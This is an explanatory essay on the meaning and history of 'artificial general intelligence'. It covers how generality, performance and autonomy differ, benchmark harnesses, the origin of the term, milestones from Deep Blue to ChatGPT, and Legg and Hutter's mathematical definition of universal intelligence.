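# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and whether it is the next step after narrow AI

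## What do "narrow" and "general" mean when people speak of AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. For most of its history AI has been narrow, with each program doing one thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A common account treats narrow AI and AGI as stages, with AGI becoming the target once machines have mastered enough particular tasks. By September 2026 some people in the industry spoke as if they had already reached AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing at the launch of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term is unclear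 partly because people conflate several things that are easy enough to tell apart.

### Generality and performance

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task, or one family of tasks, however well it does them. For example, Stockfish, a free chess program, takes in a position, searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and outputs the move that leads to the best one. It plays better than any human, but it has no way of receiving a question about French grammar, and somebody would have to rewrite it to make it play draughts.

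A pocket calculator is a more extreme case. It multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses it as his example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. However, a calculator may not count as AI. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts systems into a grid. It puts calculator software and Stockfish in the column for narrow systems, with calculator software at the lowest level of performance, "No AI", and Stockfish at the highest, "Superhuman".

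Early language models, by contrast, were general but not very capable. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, made things up and drifted off topic, and a competent person would have easily beaten it at most tasks. Yet a user could ask it in ordinary English to translate a sentence, summarise an article, write a poem or sketch some code, and it would try, though OpenAI had not written a separate program for any of these tasks. In *Winter Garden*, the writer Robin Sloan stresses that this open-endedness surprised even the people who had built the models. He dates the arrival of AGI to the GPT-3 paper, while admitting that his view is extreme.

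Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Stockfish scores at the top for performance and near the bottom for generality, while GPT-3 is roughly the reverse. The chatbots of September 2023 were still like GPT-3 in this respect. Morris and colleagues rated them "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) at short essays and simple coding, but only "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) at most other tasks, including mathematics.

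Generality and performance are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold of performance. GPT-3 was very general if the threshold is a recognisable attempt, but its range shrinks to almost nothing if the threshold is work that a professional would approve. Much of the argument about AGI is about where to set that threshold. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had already arrived, mainly because language models could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models had this breadth, but replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough across it to count as AGI.

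"General" does not mean "human-level", though writers often use the terms interchangeably. In a story from *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), a company unveils its new AI, and a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails, and the makers explain that they have built a human-level AI and that most people can't do those things either. A machine with exactly human abilities would have human limitations, which a general one need not have. People also differ in how broad their abilities are, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out, so "as broad as a person's" doesn't specify which person. That paper finds wide agreement on generality among writers who favour the term AGI. It sets the philosopher Nick Bostrom apart from the broader discussion of human-level machines because he denies that a machine would need "general" intelligence to match or exceed what human intelligence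 achieves.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing each step. Morris and colleagues rate it on a scale that runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They treat it separately from the other two dimensions because greater ability makes greater autonomy possible, but the owners of a very capable system may still choose to approve each action it takes.

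In their example, a self-driving car that could go anywhere with nobody at the wheel would be about as autonomous as a machine can get, but they would still class it as narrow because it only drives. The chatbots of 2023, by contrast, could discuss almost anything but did nothing until somebody typed a message.

Some definitions of AGI do include autonomy. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, reads the initials as "autonomous general intelligence" and attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which it says only humans have so far. It also describes the general AI of recent years as tool-like and mostly taking no action on its own. That description is now dated. OpenAI says that Astra, once given a goal, can fill in forms, research a topic online, and install and troubleshoot software largely by itself, according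 to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The same article notes that OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", requires autonomy as well as breadth. A machine that only answered questions, however intelligent, would therefore not be AGI under the charter, though it could be under the grid of Morris and colleagues.

### How developers train and test these systems

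A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers so that the word that really came next would have received a higher probability. Developers then train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. As Musser explains, predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, although the task sounds as narrow as chess.

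Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The system tries something, a scoring rule or a human judge rates the outcome, and the algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The method is neither narrow nor general. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with a win as the reward. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI names reinforcement learning among the methods behind Astra.

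Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts an AI agent in game-like environments it has never met, gives it no instructions, and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to keep test items private, because repeating answers seen during training shows little about a system's general ability.

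A score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's own harness, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

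A company that chooses its own test conditions has an interest in the result, but the leaner set-up isn't clearly fairer, since a person playing the same game would remember their recent thoughts. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, which is awkward, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Anyone who says how general a model is should also say which harness it was tested with.

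A percentage also means little without a human baseline, which consists of the people researchers compare the system with and the score those people reached. These baselines vary more than the phrase "human level" suggests.

- ARC Prize compares Astra with the median person it tested, and reports that the model needed fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels.
- Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine.
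- Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so that a machine's English prose competes with that of fluent writers of English.

Differences between definitions can determine whether a system counts as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues. The two aren't quite the same, because Morris and colleagues compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. The median adult cannot write a working computer program, so a machine could match that adult at programming and still fall far short of the median programmer.

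Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all mental tasks, is above all these baselines. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They say a superintelligence should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. In everyday talk, the line between AGI and superintelligence has blurred. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, and that others mean something else, such as machine consciousness.

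### Consciousness and Searle's "strong AI"

The mix-up with consciousness goes back to 1980, when the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. He argued against this view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. His answers are so good that everyone outside takes him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

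Searle grants that the answers in this story are perfect, but disputes whether any understanding lies behind them. Most definitions of AGI concern only how well a system performs. Some writers use "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, so readers have to check which sense an author intends.

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI because they want to define it by what a system can do, regardless of the process behind it. They add that scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious. Consciousness and general ability could each exist without the other. A mouse presumably feels pain but cannot do office work, and a machine might do every office job without feeling anything. Whether a machine has experiences may matter a great deal morally, but knowing the answer would not tell us whether it is AGI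 in the sense most researchers use.

### What "after narrow AI comes AGI" asserts

The familiar statement packs three claims into one sentence, and they need different kinds of evidence.

It makes a historical claim that the field adopts AGI as its goal once machines reach the narrow milestones. This can be checked against founding documents, company missions and funding. There is some support for it. Genewein and colleagues write that over the last decade human-level AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, and machines mastered Go in the same decade. But Morris and colleagues trace the aim of human-level intelligence back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, four decades before a computer beat the world chess champion, so at least the ambition came before the milestones.

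The statement also assumes AGI is a definite target that a laboratory can recognisably hit or miss. But the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) would clearly give different verdicts on the same machine. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asks for flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar put AGI at the point where an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is close to what others call superintelligence. Even a single definition can leave large gaps. Morris and colleagues, for example, do not settle which tasks make up generality, or what share of them a system must master. A vague target can still guide work, as doctors aim at good health without a sharp definition of it, but it makes a claim to have reached AGI very hard to check.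 Burnell and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI.

The final claim is causal, that gains on narrow tasks lead to general ability. Definitions cannot settle it. Testing it requires experiments on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another, and evidence of what happened when developers pushed particular skills further. Decades of work on chess engines made them better at chess but did not give them general ability. Language models look like the counterexample. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas explains this by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, one that leads to a much broader capacity once a machine has mastered it. If he is right, some narrow tasks lead to broader ability and most do not, which is a much weaker claim than that narrow progress in general leads to AGI. Evidence from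 humans does not support him, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but he replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are, but they say it is unclear whether today's methods will produce AGI at all.

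## Where did the term AGI come from, and how did it become the stated goal?

General intelligence was a goal of AI research before machines had mastered narrow tasks, and the documents that founded the field are mostly about it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months studying artificial intelligence the following summer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves, and solve kinds of problems that only humans could solve at the time.

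The ambition was general from the start, but the proposal divided the work into seven topics, including self-improvement and creativity, none of which was a game or a product. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs. They hoped only for a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems.

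### Early predictions

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, aimed directly for generality. Their program, the General Problem Solver, which they built with the programmer Cliff Shaw, compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start, so he needs a new battery.

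Because this procedure was separate from the facts about any one problem, it could work on logic proofs as well as puzzles. But for each new problem, a person had to supply the possible situations, the available actions, and a table showing which actions reduced which differences. Preparing these is often most of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that the program's grand name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

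Simon was very optimistic about how long this would take. In 1958, he and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

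Simon expected machines to master chess by 1968 and all human work by 1985. Both dates were wrong, the one for chess by about thirty years. His forecasts give the familiar statement some support, since a leading founder of the field did expect the chess machine to come before the general one. But he already had the general machine in mind and saw chess as a step toward it.

### Why the field retreated to separate problems

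One reason for the retreat was mathematical. A program that has ten possible actions at each step must consider 100 sequences of two steps, and 10 billion sequences of ten, so methods that worked on toy puzzles were impractical for realistic problems. The mathematician James Lighthill emphasized this "combinatorial explosion" in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government then cut its support for the field. Agencies in both Britain and the United States wanted applications, and Congress had already told the Defense Department to fund research with a direct military use.

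Researchers also found that detailed knowledge of one subject often got better results than a general method. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules taken from specialists to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind evaluation, its recommendations did at least as well as those of Stanford's doctors. But it had no other information about medicine. John McCarthy, who had led the Dartmouth proposal, pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of antibiotics for cholera, by which time the patient would probably have died of the disease. MYCIN was still useful because a doctor would know to treat the dehydration.

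Japan briefly revived general goals in 1982, when it started its ten-year Fifth Generation project. The project's aims, which it missed, included machines that could carry on a casual conversation. Confidence in the field collapsed in the late 1980s, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of "human-level" AI for fear that colleagues would see them as dreamers. People who claimed to be building a mind had nothing to show that compared with speech recognition, where researchers could point to error rates that fell from year to year and could sell the results.

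Some researchers kept pursuing general intelligence. Newell continued to work on general architectures, and Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down by hand the common-sense facts that MYCIN lacked. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that work on perception and movement would eventually meet work on reasoning, and that joining them would produce fully intelligent machines. People who shared his view saw narrow work as a way to reach the general goal.

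Others thought the field had gone in the wrong direction. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argued in 2006 that AI ought to study general-purpose systems that adapt to their surroundings and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources (Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence*). People who shared this complaint needed another name for such work, because most of what was called "AI" was now the narrow kind.

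### Who named it

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for diplomats to stop. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that meet three conditions:

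- They rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed.
- They can acquire general knowledge and reason with it.
- They are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. He also expected real systems to develop in odd and varied ways and to bypass human equivalence, which fairly describes how uneven AI abilities turned out to be.

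His paper seems to have had no influence on the researchers who made the term popular. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he learned of the paper only some years after he had started using the phrase. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too, and he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel wasn't especially fond of it but liked the other suggestions less. He has since been less sure of the details, and has said the idea may have come from another researcher, Peter Voss.

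The editors had considered "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied existing systems were weak, which seemed rude to their makers and odd for a chess computer that had beaten the world champion. He also objected that it already had a meaning in philosophy, from Searle's argument about minds. "General intelligence" called to mind the *g* factor, the common factor that psychologists find behind people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel admitted that "general" was also imperfect, because every real system will be better at some things than others.

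Voss's chapter for the book, *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), shows what the contributors had in mind. It defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire knowledge in a wide range of domains, or more briefly, the ability to learn anything. Gubrud had defined it differently, so the term already had more than one meaning before most AI researchers had heard of it. A machine that could already do every job but could learn nothing new would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition and fail Voss's, while a very good learner that nobody had taught yet would meet only Voss's.

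The book *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2006) was mostly written in 2002 and 2003, but its publisher dates the hardcover to November 2006. In May 2006, Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. About 40 researchers attended, according to Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates. The University of Memphis hosted the first full conference in 2008, and the community has held one every year since.

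Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that his motives were to attract money and volunteers to his own projects more easily and to encourage the research more widely. The workshop convinced him that many AI researchers had been privately interested in general intelligence, and that some had even been working on it, but had kept quiet to protect their reputations. Most people at the workshop already had the goal and were tired of hiding it. Goertzel also said that the field had grown without any dramatic success. Both points weaken the idea that success on narrow tasks created the goal.

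Wang writes that to many of them, AGI is simply the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

### Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo and ChatGPT

Meanwhile, narrow AI was reaching highly publicized milestones. People expected a lot to follow from each one, so these milestones are a good test of whether success in narrow AI turned the field toward AGI.

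IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

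Deep Blue could not hold a conversation. It examined around 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for chess, and IBM retired it after the match. Attention immediately turned to Go, which has far more legal moves at each turn than chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that year that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. McCarthy was more disappointed than impressed by Deep Blue. He had thought of chess as AI's fruit fly, a simple subject from which researchers could learn general lessons, and he complained that they were breeding fruit flies to race instead.

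Watson, also from IBM, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against two of the show's greatest champions. It produced many candidate answers from a large store of text, scored the evidence for each in many ways, and pressed the buzzer when its confidence in the best answer was high enough. A quiz about everything from opera to geography looks much more general than chess. IBM said the technology would help doctors diagnose and treat patients, and several hospitals signed up.

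The hospital projects went badly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system for cancer care and shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Patients' records are messier than quiz clues, and a doctor has to do much more than find a missing name. Searle wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson didn't know it had won. Answering questions had once seemed to require understanding, but after Watson, critics asked for evidence of understanding itself.

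In March 2016, much sooner than Hut had suggested, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. When DeepMind first described the program that January, it wrote that experts had thought such a feat was at least a decade away. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions through training, whereas programmers had written Deep Blue's method of judging them by hand. DeepMind hoped that the same kind of learning would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease.

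This hope was partly right. Two developers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold was a separate system, designed and trained for that task, and it cannot play Go. AlphaGo's success did change the argument, because it was now hard to name a board game that could settle it. Wang writes that this success, along with claims that a machine had passed the Turing test, reopened the discussion of what artificial intelligence is really about. He leaves Watson and AlphaGo out of his list of representative AGI projects because neither was clearly aimed at AGI.

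OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". The company did not expect much from it, and the scale of the response surprised its staff. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. People had held high expectations for such machines long before ChatGPT. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a judge exchanging typed messages could tell a machine from a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of this test with five-minute conversations. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, to act like a particular sort of person, judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

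Few people concluded that the matter was settled. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had already proposed a replacement in 2023, in which an AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million, restating the goal in terms of what a system can get done. Still, ChatGPT had GPT-3's breadth, which the other three milestones lacked, so people had some reason to ask whether it was AGI or an early form of it.

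### The AI effect and the opposite habit

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. For example, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that successful AI programs become part of some other field, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. Reading printed text, for instance, was once a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary feature of a scanner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people stop finding it magical and call it just a computation.

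Brooks and McCorduck make it sound unfair to discount what machines achieve, and sometimes it is. People who want to keep a special place for humans may find a reason to dismiss whatever a machine does. But changing one's mind about chess can also be reasonable. Hofstadter believed that only a general intelligence could play chess as well as Deep Blue did. Deep Blue was not one, so he was wrong about chess, and no one had to raise the bar for general intelligence to see that. Simon's 1965 standard was any work a man can do, and in 1997 Deep Blue fell as far short of it as any other chess program.

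The complaint is stronger for the Turing test, which Turing described decades before any machine could pass it. Someone who accepted the test in 2010 and rejected it once chatbots started passing should explain what changed. A decent answer is that fooling a stranger for five minutes turned out to require less than people had assumed, as did playing chess. But anyone who gives that answer about every test should say what result would persuade them.

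People also lower the bar to claim success. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its ignorance and strange English to his age and nationality. The 30% pass mark was also doubtful, because the organisers took it from a forecast. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would guess wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

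An ambitious name can also lower the bar, as McDermott complained about the General Problem Solver. Wang notes that several large companies have labelled their results "steps towards AGI". He also warns that people who say a system has a capability have often seen it succeed in one case and do not know whether it would in most. A critic risks very little by raising the bar, but a company that lowers it may gain customers and investors, so its announcements deserve particular suspicion.

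### How AGI became a company mission

Shane Legg connects the small research community with the companies that came later. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and they intended from the start to build general intelligence. Saying so in public was still uncomfortable. In a talk beside San Francisco Bay that August, Hassabis began to say he would discuss approaches to building something, then stalled before saying "AGI", according to an article that the Society of Petroleum Engineers republished.

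That was six months before Watson's victory and almost six years before AlphaGo's. DeepMind was already pursuing AGI when it chose Go as a hard problem on which to develop methods it hoped to use more widely. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, after DeepMind had shown a system that learned to play several Atari games from screen images. This fairly narrow result helped attract a very rich owner, but the company had already held its goal for years.

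OpenAI followed a similar order. Its founders announced the company in December 2015, three months before the match in Seoul, and wrote about the good and harm human-level AI might do. The charter made AGI the company's explicit mission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, dates the charter to April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. In the years between, OpenAI also worked on narrow projects, such as a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube.

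Meta fits the familiar statement better, because its stated goal came after a public milestone. Its AI laboratory dated from 2013, but Mark Zuckerberg did not announce that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence until January 2024, after the success of ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT is not a very good example of a narrow milestone, since it can discuss almost anything. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disliked the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised. By mid-2025 Zuckerberg was speaking of "superintelligence" instead.

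### A successor goal or the original one?

The history mostly contradicts the claim that AGI became the goal once machines had met the narrow milestones. The founders wanted general intelligence in 1955, before AI had reached any milestones, so Wang is broadly right to call AGI the original AI with a letter added. Deep Blue did not lead IBM to pursue general intelligence, and Goertzel's community, DeepMind and OpenAI all took it up before the successes that made them or their field famous.

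The milestones in narrow AI help explain why general intelligence became a respectable goal and who could afford to pursue it, but not where the goal came from. In 2000 a few enthusiasts were working on general intelligence, but most AI researchers were not. By the 2020s, some of the world's largest companies were. A defender of the familiar statement could therefore argue that the founders' ambition had effectively died and that narrow AI's success revived it. Some evidence supports this. Wang himself says that progress in deep learning since 2012 renewed many people's hopes of human-level AI, and investors probably would not have paid for enormous language models without results to point to.

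The goal also changed while it was out of favour. McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer of research into how intelligence works, but didn't specify how the results would be used. Gubrud's definition was about replacing people in factories and armies, and the companies' missions are closer to his because they also focus on useful work. Goertzel insisted that the conferences stay neutral about methods, because earlier discussions had tended to tie the goal to one approach. Wang writes that this has happened again. Under the influence of the media and the large companies, he says, many people now equate AGI with large language models and don't know that anyone is trying to build it another way.

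## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Gubrud and Voss defined general intelligence in words, and words such as "broad" leave room to disagree about which tasks count and how much. Several researchers have proposed formulas that leave less room, but each gives a precise score only after someone makes a choice that the mathematics does not determine.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

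The best-known proposal comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

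In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for a right answer. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good learner will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

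The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

and the symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, in bits.
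- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all computable environments, roughly those that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain practically the whole record. The complexity of an environment is, in effect, the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Since a program's length depends on the computer it is written for, Legg and Hutter fix a "reference machine", an idealised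 computer that runs all the programs.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits those four numbers and produces 58 next. They consider this preference for simple patterns part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it on average.

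This preference is so steep that an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much. That is hard to justify to someone who wants to know whether a machine could run a hospital, which is a very complicated environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this formula.

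### AIXI and its inferiors

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, lowering those of environments in which the observation was unlikely. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI doesn't need to be told the rules of a game, because it works out from experience which game it is playing.

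Legg and Hutter also use the formula to rank simpler agents. Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue would get little reward in other environments. It would rank below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action one time in ten. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up simple regularities in a great many environments.

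They are much less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain handles information from the senses, so they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a person. Universal intelligence therefore differs from having abilities as broad as a person's, and a machine could have a lot of it and still be unable to do most human jobs.

### A worked example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

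| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The specialist scores higher overall, and the generalist would have to score about 0.89 in every environment to match it. Deep Blue therefore scores low because chess is a complicated environment, not because the formula penalizes all specialists. A specialist in a very simple environment can score high.

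A different reference machine might need 10 bits for environment A and only 2 for environment C, just as a calculation that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The specialist's score would then fall to about 0.001. The generalist's would stay at 0.17, because it earns the same in every environment and the same three weights have only moved between environments. The generalist would now score more than 170 times as high as the specialist, although neither agent behaves any differently.

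The choice of machine can matter for Legg and Hutter's sum, although it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any universal machine, meaning one that can run every possible program, can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so measured complexity differs between two machines by a limited number of bits. A difference of eight bits is negligible for a file of a billion bits. But the simplest environments dominate the sum, and changing an environment's complexity by eight bits multiplies or divides its weight by 256.

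Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose it.

### How much the reference machine matters

Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how bad the problem could get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They prove that a legitimate choice of weights can give this one environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent's first action then determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, however clever it would have been afterwards. If AIXI's first action is the one that leads to hell, the supposedly perfect agent scores close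 to zero.

They also alter AIXI itself by choosing a reference machine that makes it start out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to hell. AIXI will then follow the routine for as long as it yields a little reward, and so will never discover that this belief is false. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. Bad initial beliefs are much less of a problem for a system that only makes predictions, because it receives the evidence whatever it predicts, while an agent that acts may never see the evidence that would correct it.

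Conversely, for any routine a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

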